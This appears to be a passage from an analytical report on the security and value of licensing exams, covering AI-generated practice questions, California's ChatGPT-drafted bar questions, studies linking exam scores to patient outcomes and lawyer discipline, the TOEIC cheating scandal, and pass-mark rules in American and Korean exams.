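The argument's first step is plausible but unproven, because nobody in the study compared anything with a live exam question. It probably holds for some narrow topics, where the number of sensible questions is limited.

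The next step in the argument is weaker, because questions on the same subject can have similar wording but different answers. In the last of the public questions on high blood pressure, a man's reading is still 152/94 although he exercises and eats little salt, and the answer is a thiazide diuretic. In the last of the guided ones, a man's reading is 160/100 despite similar efforts, and the answer is a calcium channel blocker. A thiazide isn't among the choices, so memorising the first answer doesn't help with the second. Someone who has learned that American guidelines accept several classes of drug as a first treatment can answer both, and will also need that knowledge at work.

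The claim about scores fails for a different reason, which is that practice can raise a score even when the questions were chosen without any knowledge of the exam. The earlier candidate knows 60 per cent of a field of 5,000 things and can expect 120 marks out of 200. She then practises on AI-written questions that cover 1,000 of those things, chosen without any such knowledge. She already knew about 600 of them, so she learns the other 400 and now knows 68 per cent of the field. Her expected score rises to 136, and about 40 of the 200 exam questions will test a point she has practised.

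Forty leaked questions would also have raised her expected score to 136, but she would have learned only 16 new things and would know 60.3 per cent of the field. Unlike with a leak, she couldn't use the AI-written questions to find out which 40 points to learn. She had to cover a fifth of the field to cover a fifth of the exam, so her score still reflects what she knows.

This also holds for a narrow topic. If there are only 30 things worth asking about high blood pressure and she has practised all 30, every question about it will look familiar, and she will also know the topic.

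Wang and colleagues concede much of this near the end of the paper, where they write that producing thousands of good questions "may resemble intensive studying rather than intentional item harvesting", though they add that either could narrow the margin of security. The printed questions are repetitive, which suggests that producing thousands of different ones would take a lot of studying. The patient is 45 years old in 18 of the 20 public questions on fever and emotional distress, and four of the ten on high blood pressure give the same estimated risk of heart disease, 8 per cent, and have the same answer. A candidate who wants to cover 1,000 different points will have to ask for questions topic by topic, using the blueprint.

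The calculation assumes that the model chooses its points independently of the exam, which would be false if the exam body drafted its questions with the same model and a similar prompt. Measured with PubMedBERT, the ten questions Claude wrote about high blood pressure had an average similarity of 0.98 to one another, so two people who ask a model for the obvious question are likely to get nearly the same one. If the exam body used the model this way, a candidate could practise on close copies of live questions that nobody had leaked, and would gain most on the points the model picks most often.

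### California's February 2025 bar exam

California drafted part of a bar exam with ChatGPT. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, wanted to let candidates sit the February 2025 exam remotely. NCBE doesn't allow that with its questions, so the State Bar needed 200 multiple-choice questions of its own, on the same subjects and similar enough that candidates could prepare in the same way. In effect, it set out to imitate NCBE's exam lawfully. NCBE wrote to the main contractor, Kaplan, about NCBE's copyright, and the State Bar agreed to pay half the cost of any lawsuit, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

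The State Bar signed its contract with Kaplan in August 2024, which left six months to write and check the questions. NCBE may take up to three years to do the same. To save work, the State Bar planned to use questions written for its first-year law students' exam. In October it realised that these didn't cover everything in criminal law and torts, so it asked ACS Ventures, the company that handled the exam's statistics, to fill the gaps.

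ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and used ChatGPT to draft questions, according to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*. ACS tidied the structure of the drafts but didn't check them for accuracy, bias or level. Panels of lawyers and law teachers later reviewed them without knowing the source of each question. A single legal expert was supposed to check all 200 questions, whereas NCBE uses two experts for each of seven subjects. Twelve days before the exam, he found six questions that might be legally wrong. The State Bar had already printed the papers, so it dropped those questions from the scoring afterwards.

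After the exam, ACS looked for questions that were too easy, too hard, had answer choices that almost nobody picked, or failed to separate strong candidates from weak ones. The results are in the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026):

| Source | Questions on the exam | Flagged for poor performance | Removed from scoring |
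|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year law exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |

ACS flagged thirteen of the AI-drafted questions, but would have flagged about five if they had been as good as the rest. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The difference in removals is much less clear, since six were removed and about four would have been at the rate for the other questions.

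The six removed questions all had negative discrimination. Discrimination measures whether people who answer a question correctly also tend to do well on the whole exam, and the State Bar's target was above 0.10. A negative figure means weaker candidates were more likely to get the question right. One criminal law question had a discrimination of −0.15, with 34 per cent choosing the official answer and 50 per cent choosing another. Such a result usually means the question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong.

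Among the questions that counted, the AI-drafted ones had slightly lower average discrimination, at 0.18, compared with 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for those from the first-year exam. They were also a little easier, with 70 per cent of answers correct, against 66 and 63 per cent. But the 0.18 average excludes the six worst AI-drafted questions, and the average for all 29 is about 0.13, based on the State Bar's figures.

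This is useful evidence about a rushed process using a 2024 model, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. Kaplan's lawyers put its questions through several rounds of review before the State Bar saw them, while nobody at ACS checked the law in ChatGPT's drafts. ACS also judged how well its own questions performed, though that should have made it more lenient, if anything.

Pretesting seems to have mattered a lot. In November 2024, the State Bar tried out 49 questions, 14 drafted by ChatGPT and 35 written by Kaplan. It kept the 35 that performed best, 11 from ChatGPT and 24 from Kaplan. In that small sample, the AI-drafted questions did at least as well as Kaplan's.

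The breakdown by subject in the California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026) fits this explanation. ACS flagged 12 of the 21 AI questions in criminal law and torts, the subjects with the late gaps. It flagged only one of the eight in other subjects, at least seven of which must have come through the November trial.

None of these figures is an error rate for AI-written questions. The six questions the expert doubted were 3 per cent of the exam's questions from all sources. In the family medicine study, two doctors reviewed 16 of the AI-written questions. They thought most needed minor or substantial edits and a few needed a complete rewrite.

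The mistakes in that study's printed questions are easy to miss when each question is read alone. One question gives colorectal cancer screening as the right test for a healthy 45-year-old man. Another, about a very similar man, marks a colonoscopy wrong and a cholesterol test right. A candidate who applied what she learned from the first question would get the second one wrong.

### The court's response and later rules

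In April 2025, the State Bar disclosed the use of AI and reported that the scored questions had a combined reliability of 0.89, above the target of 0.80 (State Bar of California (2025)). That is good for the exam as a whole, but the figure covers all 171 scored questions, so it is weak evidence about the 23 that ChatGPT had drafted.

The announcement surprised people who should already have known. The California Supreme Court had suggested in October 2024 that the State Bar look at technologies such as AI. But GovTech reported that Alex Chan, who chaired the committee that oversees the exam, said State Bar officials hadn't told the committee in advance. The auditor found that staff hadn't told the executive director or the board either, and that nobody still at the State Bar could say who had made the decision.

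On 2 May 2025 the court accepted the scoring. It said it remained concerned about how the State Bar had drafted the questions, including the undisclosed use of AI, and ordered it to return to NCBE's multiple-choice questions for July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). The State Bar had also lowered the pass mark and estimated some missing scores, but it did so because the exam software kept crashing.

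Mary Basick, an assistant law school dean at UC Irvine, suggested that AI might explain candidates' complaints about oddly drafted questions (GovTech). It may explain some, but 27 of the 40 flagged questions came from Kaplan, which says it used no AI, or from the first-year exam.

The California Supreme Court changed its bar exam rules in September 2025. The committee must now review every question and set standards for choosing the experts who check new ones. A company that writes questions must have no financial interest that could create a conflict, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Amendments to Rules Governing the Bar Exam* (2025). This last rule matters because Kaplan sells bar courses as well as writing exam questions, and a company that does both has to keep its exam writers separate from the people who write its practice questions.

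In November 2025 the State Bar adopted a policy that requires its board to approve any use of AI to draft bar questions. It also plans to use 21 legal experts, three for each subject, instead of one. When the audit came out in July 2026, the State Bar of California (2026) accepted the recommendations but disagreed with some of the findings. These reforms may matter less if California adopts NCBE's NextGen exam in July 2028, as the State Bar has recommended.

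The auditor said that using AI to develop questions "was not inherently problematic", but criticised the lack of oversight. That seems right about quality, but using ChatGPT also raises a security problem. OpenAI received the text of 29 exam questions months before candidates saw them. Anyone who asked ChatGPT that autumn for multiple-choice questions on the same points of criminal procedure was using the same source as the exam. There is no sign that this helped any candidate, but the State Bar created the situation in which resemblance comes closest to being a leak.

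### Estimating difficulty without candidates

Exam bodies could also use AI to judge questions written by people. Pretesting is slow, and every candidate who sees an unscored question could pass it on. If a model could predict how hard a new question was, fewer candidates would need to see it before it was scored.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on the 667 retired USMLE questions and 528 questions from the physician assistants' exam. In their best single method, they showed a model two questions at a time and asked which was harder. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question a score *s* and assumes that question *i* is judged harder than question *j* with probability *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). A question with three times the score of another should therefore be judged harder in three out of four comparisons.

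With some further information added, the predicted rankings had correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best entry in the 2024 competition had a correlation of 0.25 on the same USMLE questions. This is progress, but a correlation of 0.45 still leaves many questions far from their true place. An exam body could use such predictions to choose which questions to pretest, but it couldn't safely skip the pretest.

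If models built to estimate the difficulty of medical questions can't do so reliably, candidates also have little reason to trust an assistant's claim that its twenty questions are "at Step 1 level". Someone who gets 80 per cent on an AI-written mock exam can't conclude that she would pass the real one. The official practice exam is a much better guide, because the exam body knows how real candidates did on its questions.

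### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues suggest that exam bodies keep practice questions and live questions in strictly separate pools, and use AI freely only to expand the practice pool. For live questions, they recommend that an expert invent the case and that AI only help polish it, for instance by improving the wrong answer options. This reduces the risk that an exam body and its candidates get the same question from the same model. It saves less money than having AI write the first draft, but a candidate's chatbot is unlikely to come up with an odd case from an expert's own clinic.

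They also recommend routine similarity checks. An exam body could have several popular models write thousands of questions from its public blueprint, then compare each new draft with those questions and rewrite any draft that is too similar. It can make the comparison with an encoder on its own computers, so it doesn't need to send the drafts to anyone else.

The checks would raise many false alarms, though. Comparing 2,000 live questions with 10,000 AI-written ones means 20 million pairs. If one pair in 100,000 crossed the threshold, editors would have 200 to read, and judging by the questions on high blood pressure, many would probably share only vocabulary. Editors should look for pairs in which knowing one answer reveals the other, and an encoder can't identify those by itself.

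A larger secure pool is a good defence against real leaks. If a friend passed on 40 recalled questions, a candidate could expect to meet about four of them with the earlier pool of 2,000, but about two if the pool were doubled. At Rudner's prices, the extra 2,000 questions would cost $3 million to $5 million, and AI would reduce only the drafting cost.

A larger pool of live questions doesn't reduce accidental resemblance. If the pool doubles, twice as many questions will resemble something in a candidate's practice set, but each is half as likely to appear on her exam, so the expected number of familiar questions stays the same. This isn't a serious weakness, because accidental resemblance doesn't distort scores the way a leak does. A candidate who has practised that widely has usually learned the material.

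Publishing less about an exam would be a poor remedy. Wang and colleagues suggest that exam bodies might adjust how much detail they put in public materials, so that models have less to work from. A vaguer blueprint would make AI-written questions less accurate, but it would also make honest candidates' study plans less accurate. Candidates who can't find out what an exam covers also have more reason to ask someone who has just taken it, as radiology's recalls suggest.

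## How far a pass protects the public

Patients and clients usually cannot judge a professional's competence. Someone with chest pain has no time to compare doctors, and a client who loses a case may never learn that a better lawyer would have won it. Patients and clients therefore rely on the licence, and so on the exam behind it. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) quotes the American testing standards: "the primary purpose of licensure or certification is to protect the public".

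A pass protects the public only if the exam measures something that matters at work and people just above the pass mark do better work than people just below it. If both are true, a leak of exam questions harms the public by letting through candidates the exam would otherwise have stopped. A leak can certainly change who passes, but it is harder to show that the exam stops the people who would do worse work.

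### Exam scores and patients

Some of the best evidence comes from Canada, where doctors take a written exam and a clinical skills exam in which people play patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training.

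The written exam also predicted complaints, especially the part that asks only about the decisions in a case where a mistake could hurt the patient. A score two standard deviations lower on that part was associated with 51 per cent more complaints, compared with 25 per cent more for the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Scores on two other parts of the skills exam, on examining patients and on solving problems, were not linked to complaints.

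An exam's value depends on what it tests. The USMLE dropped its clinical skills exam in 2021, and its remaining multiple-choice exams may miss much of what upsets patients. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, supervisors' ratings of trainees' communication and professionalism matched what patients said about the same doctors a year or so later.

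Patients sometimes complain about a doctor's rudeness even when their treatment was correct, and many never report poor treatment by a polite doctor. Death rates are a more objective measure. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania, all managed by doctors who had trained abroad. Each extra point on the Step 2 clinical knowledge exam was associated with a 0.2 per cent lower death rate, or about 4 per cent for a typical difference of 20 points.

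*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from a later, larger study led by Norcini that included American graduates. The reanalysis covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and separated differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. When a doctor's average USMLE score was one standard deviation higher, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6 per cent lower, with a plausible range of 1 to 11 per cent. Since 2.7 per cent of the patients died, that is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

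Some other factors mattered more than exam scores. Differences between hospitals accounted for more of the variation in deaths than differences between doctors. When doctors had the same scores, patients of foreign graduates had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. This was nearly three times the difference associated with one standard deviation of score. Foreign graduates face tough selection before they can practise in the United States, which may explain some of the gap.

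Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, had a stronger design because they compared doctors within the same hospital. Otherwise a link could arise simply because good hospitals hire high scorers. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. Of these patients, 3.5 per cent died within a week. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on ABIM's certification exam were 8 per cent less likely to die within a week than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The difference was smaller for deaths within 30 days, which were 3.5 per cent less likely.

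Supervisors' ratings at the end of training, including their ratings of medical knowledge, had no clear link with any of the outcomes. This weakens the case for replacing exams with supervisors' judgement. It also affects how to interpret studies in which exams seem to predict only other exams. For example, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that in family medicine, USMLE scores predicted later exam results but not supervisors' ratings. That may be because the ratings were the weaker measure.

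People who work for exam bodies did much of this research. Gray is a researcher at ABIM, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), and Abulela and colleagues did their reanalysis within NBME. The exam bodies hold the scores, so outsiders can't easily do such work without their cooperation. An independent check would make the results more convincing, but the data behind the USMLE reanalysis aren't available to other researchers.

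Researchers can't assign exam scores at random, so high scorers may have healthier patients mainly because they are more conscientious, rather than because they know the tested material. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* raises this objection to the 2014 study, which it interprets as implying a causal link. The objection matters less for screening, because an exam that identifies careless doctors protects patients whether or not doctors need the knowledge it tests. It matters more for exam preparation, because if conscientiousness explains the whole link, a candidate who studies harder to raise her score won't necessarily treat patients any better.

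### Just above and just below the pass mark

We learn little about the pass mark by comparing doctors who scored in the top quarter with those in the bottom quarter. About nine in ten candidates pass ABIM's exam at the first attempt, so most of the doctors in the bottom quarter had passed. A leak usually helps someone pass who would otherwise have scored a little below the pass mark, and the relevant comparison is with someone who scored a little above it.

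If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so Gray's 8 per cent gap, if spread evenly, comes to about 3 per cent per standard deviation. If the standard deviation on our 200-question exam is 15 marks, the earlier candidate, who can expect 120, is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the pass mark of 130. Her patients' risk of dying in the first week would be about 2 per cent higher than that of patients of someone exactly at the pass mark, which means a risk of roughly 3.57 per cent instead of 3.50.

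A difference of seven deaths in 10,000 is too small for any one patient to notice, but for a doctor who admits 500 such patients a year, it adds up to about one extra patient death every three years.

That calculation assumes that the link is causal and follows a straight line, so it could be wrong in either direction. The danger might rise steeply below some level of knowledge, or it might not change around the pass mark. Researchers can rarely check, because people who fail don't practise. Abulela and colleagues say that the missing low scorers probably make the link look weaker than it is, and that they didn't look for a threshold.

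Tamblyn and colleagues tested the shape of the relationship between scores and complaints. For communication scores, the complaint rate fell from 4.26 in the bottom quarter to 2.92, 2.68 and 2.51 in the next three. These rates look like a drop followed by a plateau, but the data were also consistent with a straight line. For the clinical decision questions, complaints rose as scores fell from 600 to 450, with no clear trend outside that range. The average score was about 525, so that range included many doctors with scores near the average.

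Their study also included 52 doctors who never passed the skills exam but received licences while the new rule was being phased in. Their complaint record would be especially useful here, but the paper doesn't report it separately. At the average rate, they would have had only about ten upheld complaints in total, too few for a reliable comparison.

Comparisons of certified and uncertified doctors come closer to measuring the effect of passing the exam, though many uncertified doctors may never have taken it. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews several of these comparisons. In a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, certified doctors were more likely to give recommended treatments such as aspirin, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another study of heart attacks did find lower death rates among certified doctors' patients.

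None of this research covers someone who knows half the material and passes because she bought 75 of the questions. People who know that little would normally fail, so the studies have no data on them.

### Lawyers' scores and discipline

The evidence on lawyers is weaker. Nobody counts a lawyer's lost cases the way hospitals count deaths, so researchers use state bar discipline records instead. Those records mostly cover misconduct such as taking clients' money, so they may miss lawyers who are honest but incompetent.

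Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission-test results at their law school. Using a model fitted to about 105,000 lawyers, they estimated that someone who just reached California's pass mark of 1440 had an 8.8 per cent chance of public discipline over 35 years. The chance was 19 per cent for someone who scored 1330, a pass mark then under discussion, and 3.7 per cent for people who passed at the first attempt, whose average score was about 1550.

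The model's obvious weakness is that it gives everyone from the same law school much the same estimated score. Its results may therefore reflect differences between schools, including the kind of work their graduates do. Lawyers who practise alone handle clients' money themselves and have no colleagues to catch a missed deadline. If graduates of less selective schools more often practise alone, they would face more discipline even if the exam measured nothing useful.

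Anderson and Muller partly answer this with a second test that doesn't rely on the estimates. Most people admitted in December had passed in July, usually at their first attempt, while more than half of those admitted in June had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 per cent of the December group and 9.1 per cent of the June group had a record of discipline. After adjusting for the mix of first-time passers and repeaters in each group, they estimate rates of about 4 per cent for first-time passers and over 12 per cent for repeaters. They claim only an association, because repeaters may also differ in the work they find.

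Their result also shows a limit of the exam, because the repeaters eventually passed and got the same licence. Our candidate with an 8 or 9 per cent chance of passing each time would have about a 36 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if she learned nothing between them.

California lawyers are almost never disciplined in their first ten years, which is also odd, because one would expect a shortage of basic knowledge to do the most damage then. California lowered its pass mark to 1390 in 2020. Anderson and Muller's formula gives someone with that score a 12.7 per cent chance of being disciplined over 35 years, but because discipline comes so late, there won't be much evidence for or against that estimate until the 2030s.

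### Licensing lawyers without the exam

Four states that ended "diploma privilege" in the 1980s provide a better test. Under that system, a law degree alone entitles the graduate to a licence (Christopher, 2023). *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compared lawyers licensed before and after the change. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years. Small differences then appeared, and after twenty years they were larger but still modest.

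This suggests that requiring the exam prevents some misconduct, though the effect is small and takes time to appear. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the exact pass mark, because Rozema compared having an exam with having none.

Wisconsin still has diploma privilege, which lets graduates of its two law schools practice there without taking the bar exam. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* finds that Wisconsin lawyers attract complaints at a similar rate to lawyers elsewhere, and that those licensed by diploma face public discipline at the same rate as the state's other lawyers. It concludes that requiring the exam has no effect on misconduct. Above the Law's *ABA Disciplinary Study Throws Water On 'Bar Exam Protects The Public' Argument* (2020) makes the same case, pointing out that Arizona and Nevada require the exam and have much higher complaint rates than Wisconsin.

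But complaint rates vary between states for reasons unrelated to exams. Tamblyn and colleagues cite rates that range from 0.02 complaints per doctor in Wisconsin to 0.20 in Alabama, although doctors in both states take national licensing exams. People in Wisconsin may complain less, or regulators there may count complaints differently. The comparison within Wisconsin avoids this problem, but the two groups went to different law schools, and the state sets course requirements for students who want diploma privilege. Requiring a diploma from a supervised curriculum also screens candidates, so Wisconsin doesn't show what would happen if a state licensed anyone with any law degree.

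Critics of the bar exam often want to replace it with a different kind of assessment. Howe (2024) calls the exam redundant and a poor measure of competence, and urges Vermont to adopt "diploma-plus" routes, describing New Hampshire's as a model. Selected students there spend two years taking practical courses, working with simulated clients and building portfolios that bar examiners review. In 2024 Oregon opened a route in which graduates work under a supervising lawyer for at least 675 hours and submit samples of their work for grading.

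These routes test interviewing and negotiation directly, and client work can't be leaked in advance as exam questions can. But they depend on supervisors' judgement, which did badly in Gray's study of doctors, and an employer who needs staff has a reason to be lenient. Oregon reduces that risk by having bar examiners grade the portfolios. Its route is too new for there to be evidence on how often the lawyers it admits are disciplined.

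### Accounting and finance

There is very little direct evidence on the CPA or CFA exams. For accountants, the closest study is John Barrios's *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), which examines the rule that they need 150 credit hours of college, or about five years. It found that the rule reduced the number of new CPAs without clearly improving their quality. It did not test what would happen without the exam.

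A much better study, *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020) by Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter, covers investment advisers. A 2010 change to a qualifying exam for advisers reduced its coverage of rules and ethics and added technical material. Advisers who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and year, who had passed the newer one.

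This is unusual evidence that an exam can protect the public by making candidates study, as well as by rejecting some of them. If so, leaked questions do harm even when the person who buys them would have passed anyway, because she can skip the rules she would otherwise have learned.

### Language tests and the TOEIC affair

A nurse who mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" can give a dangerous dose, even if she knows pharmacology well. Britain's nursing regulator therefore asks many nurses who trained abroad to score 7 out of 9 in most parts of the IELTS English test. In 2018 it lowered the writing requirement from 7 to 6.5 after employers complained that the higher score was excluding good nurses. As with bar scores, the dispute was about candidates close to the pass mark. There is little direct evidence on how half a point in writing affects patients.

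In 2008, Daniel Ubani, a German doctor on his first shift in Britain, killed a patient by giving ten times the normal dose of diamorphine. The death made the danger of having no check at all a public issue. One health authority had turned Ubani down over his English, but another had let him work. He blamed exhaustion and confusion between two drugs, so better English might not have saved the patient. Parliament later gave the medical regulator the power to test the English of doctors from elsewhere in Europe.

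Immigration officials also rely on language tests, for example to decide whether a student can follow a course in English. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed cheating at a London centre for TOEIC, a test run by the American company ETS. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and an invigilator read out answers to the multiple-choice questions. This fraud took place during the exam, so study material could not have caused or prevented it.

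ETS then used voice-recognition software and human listeners to look for the same voice on different candidates' recordings. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), ETS checked about 58,000 British tests, classed 58 per cent as invalid and 39 per cent as questionable, and cleared the rest. The Home Office, which runs immigration, cancelled or refused visas on this evidence, shut colleges out of the student visa system and forcibly removed about 2,500 people.

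Much of the cheating was real, and courts convicted 25 people who helped organise it. But many of the accused insisted they had taken the test themselves. Some spoke excellent English and had no obvious reason to pay a stand-in. Many had to leave the country before they could appeal, and they struggled to obtain the recordings ETS had used against them.

More than 3,000 people had won appeals by 2019. Some won on human rights grounds, so the appeals don't prove that all of them were innocent. Judges also disagreed about the evidence. In 2016 a tribunal criticised its "multiple frailties" and ruled for two students. In 2022 another tribunal found it strong enough that an accused person had to answer it.

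Peter French, a forensic expert, thought that fewer than 1% of the matches would be false. Even at 1%, about 340 of the roughly 34,000 tests that ETS called invalid would have been genuine. The National Audit Office concluded that the Home Office should have protected innocent people as vigorously as it pursued cheats. The Home Office could have done so cheaply with a short interview or a supervised retest. Either would have shown who could speak English, which was the reason for requiring the test, though not who had cheated in 2012.

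### The economists' objection

Many economists doubt that licensing protects the public enough to justify its cost. Licensing keeps some people out of an occupation, so those who get in can charge more. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that 29 per cent of American workers needed a licence and that having one was associated with about 18 per cent higher pay. Some of that difference may reflect skills that the survey didn't measure.

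In 2000, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle tested whether stricter licensing leads to better dental work by comparing the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser rules for dentists. Recruits from stricter states had no healthier teeth, although prices were higher there and dentists earned more. Kleiner and Evan Soltas later estimated that licensing reduces the total value that workers and consumers get from an occupation by about 12 per cent, even after counting what consumers will pay for better quality.

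Exams can also reduce the help available to the public by keeping people out of a profession. More than 40 per cent of the law graduates who sat the bar exam in 2019, nearly 30,000 people, failed, according to the abstract by Frisby, Erman and Quintanilla in Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?*. Some of them would have served people who now have no lawyer. Someone facing eviction, for example, may have to choose between a mediocre lawyer and none.

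Defenders of licensing reply that customers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so good practitioners leave and bad ones remain. Licensing can prevent this, and sometimes clearly has. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Mark Anderson and colleagues, found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7 per cent.

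The reply is strongest for the professions in this report. Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes doctors and lawyers because every state licenses them. Mistakes by doctors and lawyers can also do more lasting harm than a bad haircut. The dental study concerns health care, but it compared stricter with looser licensing, so it is an argument against making licensing stricter. Exams are also only one part of licensing, and they are usually cheap compared with three years of law school or four of medical school. A state that wanted more lawyers could drop some of the required schooling and keep the exam.

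### What a weak exam means for leaks

If an exam sorts people badly, a leak does less harm and there is less reason to spend money protecting the exam. Suppose leaked questions let 100 people become California lawyers who would otherwise have scored 1390 when the pass mark was 1440. By Anderson and Muller's figures, about 13 of them would face discipline over 35 years, compared with about 9 of 100 people who barely passed, so the leak would add about four cases. If *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* is right that the exam has no effect on misconduct, the leak would add none, and a secure exam would have kept those 100 people out of the profession without preventing any misconduct.

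In that case the state should fix the exam or lower the pass mark for everyone. A leak is a poor way to loosen a strict exam, because it admits people who have the right contacts or $2,000 to spend and leaves out equally able people who have neither. It also sets no minimum for what a buyer must know to pass.

An exam can also look weaker than it is. Disciplinary records are a crude measure of a lawyer's work, and people who never pass the exam aren't in the comparison. Leaks also weaken the link between scores and outcomes, so a board that let half its questions circulate for years could find that its scores predicted little and conclude that the exam wasn't worth protecting.

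## Fixed standards and limited places

An honest candidate who studies hard and passes takes a place from someone else only if the exam body fills a set number of places, rather than passing everyone who meets a standard.

### What one more pass costs other candidates

Six people sit an exam and score 82, 74, 68, 64, 61 and 57. If the exam body passes everyone who scores at least 65, three pass. If Ana, who scored 61, had prepared better and scored 70, four people would pass, and the other five would get the same results.

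If the exam body has only three places and gives them to the highest scorers, Ana passes in third place with 70, and Ben fails with 68 although he answered every question as well as before.

The two rules differ even more when everyone prepares better. If all six original scores rise by nine marks, the lowest becomes 66, so everyone passes under the fixed standard, but the same three people pass if there are only three places.

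A low pass rate doesn't mean that places are limited. Only 45 per cent of candidates passed the first CFA exam in February 2026, but everyone would have passed if they had all reached the minimum score.

### How real exams decide who passes

The main American exams have fixed standards. CPA candidates need 75 on a scale from 0 to 99, which isn't a percentage of correct answers. CFA Institute sets a minimum score for each exam, USMLE sets one for each Step, and each bar jurisdiction chooses its own. None of them caps the number of passes, but some other exams and selection systems do, at least some of the time:

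| Exam or selection | Who succeeds | What one more success costs others |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam, USMLE, US CPA exam, CFA exams | Everyone who reaches the pass mark | Nothing, apart from a tiny effect in bar essays |
| Korean tax accountant exam | Everyone who averages 60, or the top 700 if fewer than 700 do | One place in years when fewer than 700 average 60 |
| Korean CPA exam, first round in 2026 | The top 2,800, plus ties | One place, unless scores tie |
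| Japanese CPA essay exam | Everyone above a line on a scale relative to the group | A little of everyone else's score |
| IELTS for a nurse's registration | Everyone who reaches the regulator's minimum | Nothing |
| IELTS for skilled migration to Canada | The highest-ranked applicants in each round | One invitation in that round |

Korea's tax accountant exam has a fixed pass mark, but the National Tax Service also sets a minimum number of passes. KDI's *세무사법 시행령 개정(안)* (2000), a summary of a draft decree, describes a move to "absolute evaluation", under which everyone who averaged at least 60 would pass. 배 reports in *올해 세무사 700명 이상 선발…1차 시험, 오는 4월25일* that candidates in 2026 need at least 40 in every subject and an average of 60. If fewer than 700 people meet that standard, the examiners add the highest-ranked remaining candidates who scored at least 40 in every subject until 700 have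 passed.

In 2026 the cutoff fell to an average of 49.75, according to a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS by 손, in *[자막뉴스] '30점 평균인데 100점' 천재 아니면 AI 안경?*, so rank decided the last places. The top scorer later confessed to cheating with AI, according to 세계일보's *이 사람 혼자겠어?”…세무사 수석 AI 부정행위에 국가시험 불신 확산*. The cheating presumably took a place from an honest candidate just below the cutoff.

The minimum of 700 passers reflects the supply of and demand for tax accountants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimum Number of Certified Tax Accountant Passers Set at 700 This Year* (2026). Lee (2020), in *Minimum Pass Number for 2020 Tax Accountant Qualification Exam Confirmed at 700*, reports that the minimum was 700 until 2007, 630 from 2008 and 700 again from 2019. If rank decided the last places in both 2018 and 2019, someone who came 650th would have failed in 2018 but passed in 2019.

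Widespread good preparation could also end the competition for places in this exam without any change in the rules, unless the examiners responded with harder questions. If 750 people averaged 60, they would all pass, and one more person reaching that average would displace nobody. But the examiners might make the questions harder, and the pass rule doesn't prevent that. 손 reports that an anonymous person who claimed to have reviewed the previous year's first-round questions said examiners don't write the questions in two subjects to allow full marks.

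Former tax officials who are exempt from the tax law papers are not counted in the 700, so they don't take places from other candidates when they pass. But their pass mark depends on the ordinary candidates' scores, so when ordinary candidates prepare better, the officials may need higher marks too.

The Korean CPA exam is more openly competitive. 채 (2026), in *공인회계사 1차 시험, 2816명 합격…커트라인은 67.5점*, reports that 2,816 people passed the first round, which had 2,800 places, because the examiners accepted everyone who tied at the cut-off. The cut-off was 63.8 in 2023, 69.9 in 2024, 68.4 in 2025 and 67.5 in 2026. A candidate who averaged 66 would have passed in 2023 and failed in each of the next three years. We can't tell from the cut-off alone whether the other candidates had improved, the questions had become easier or the number of places had changed.

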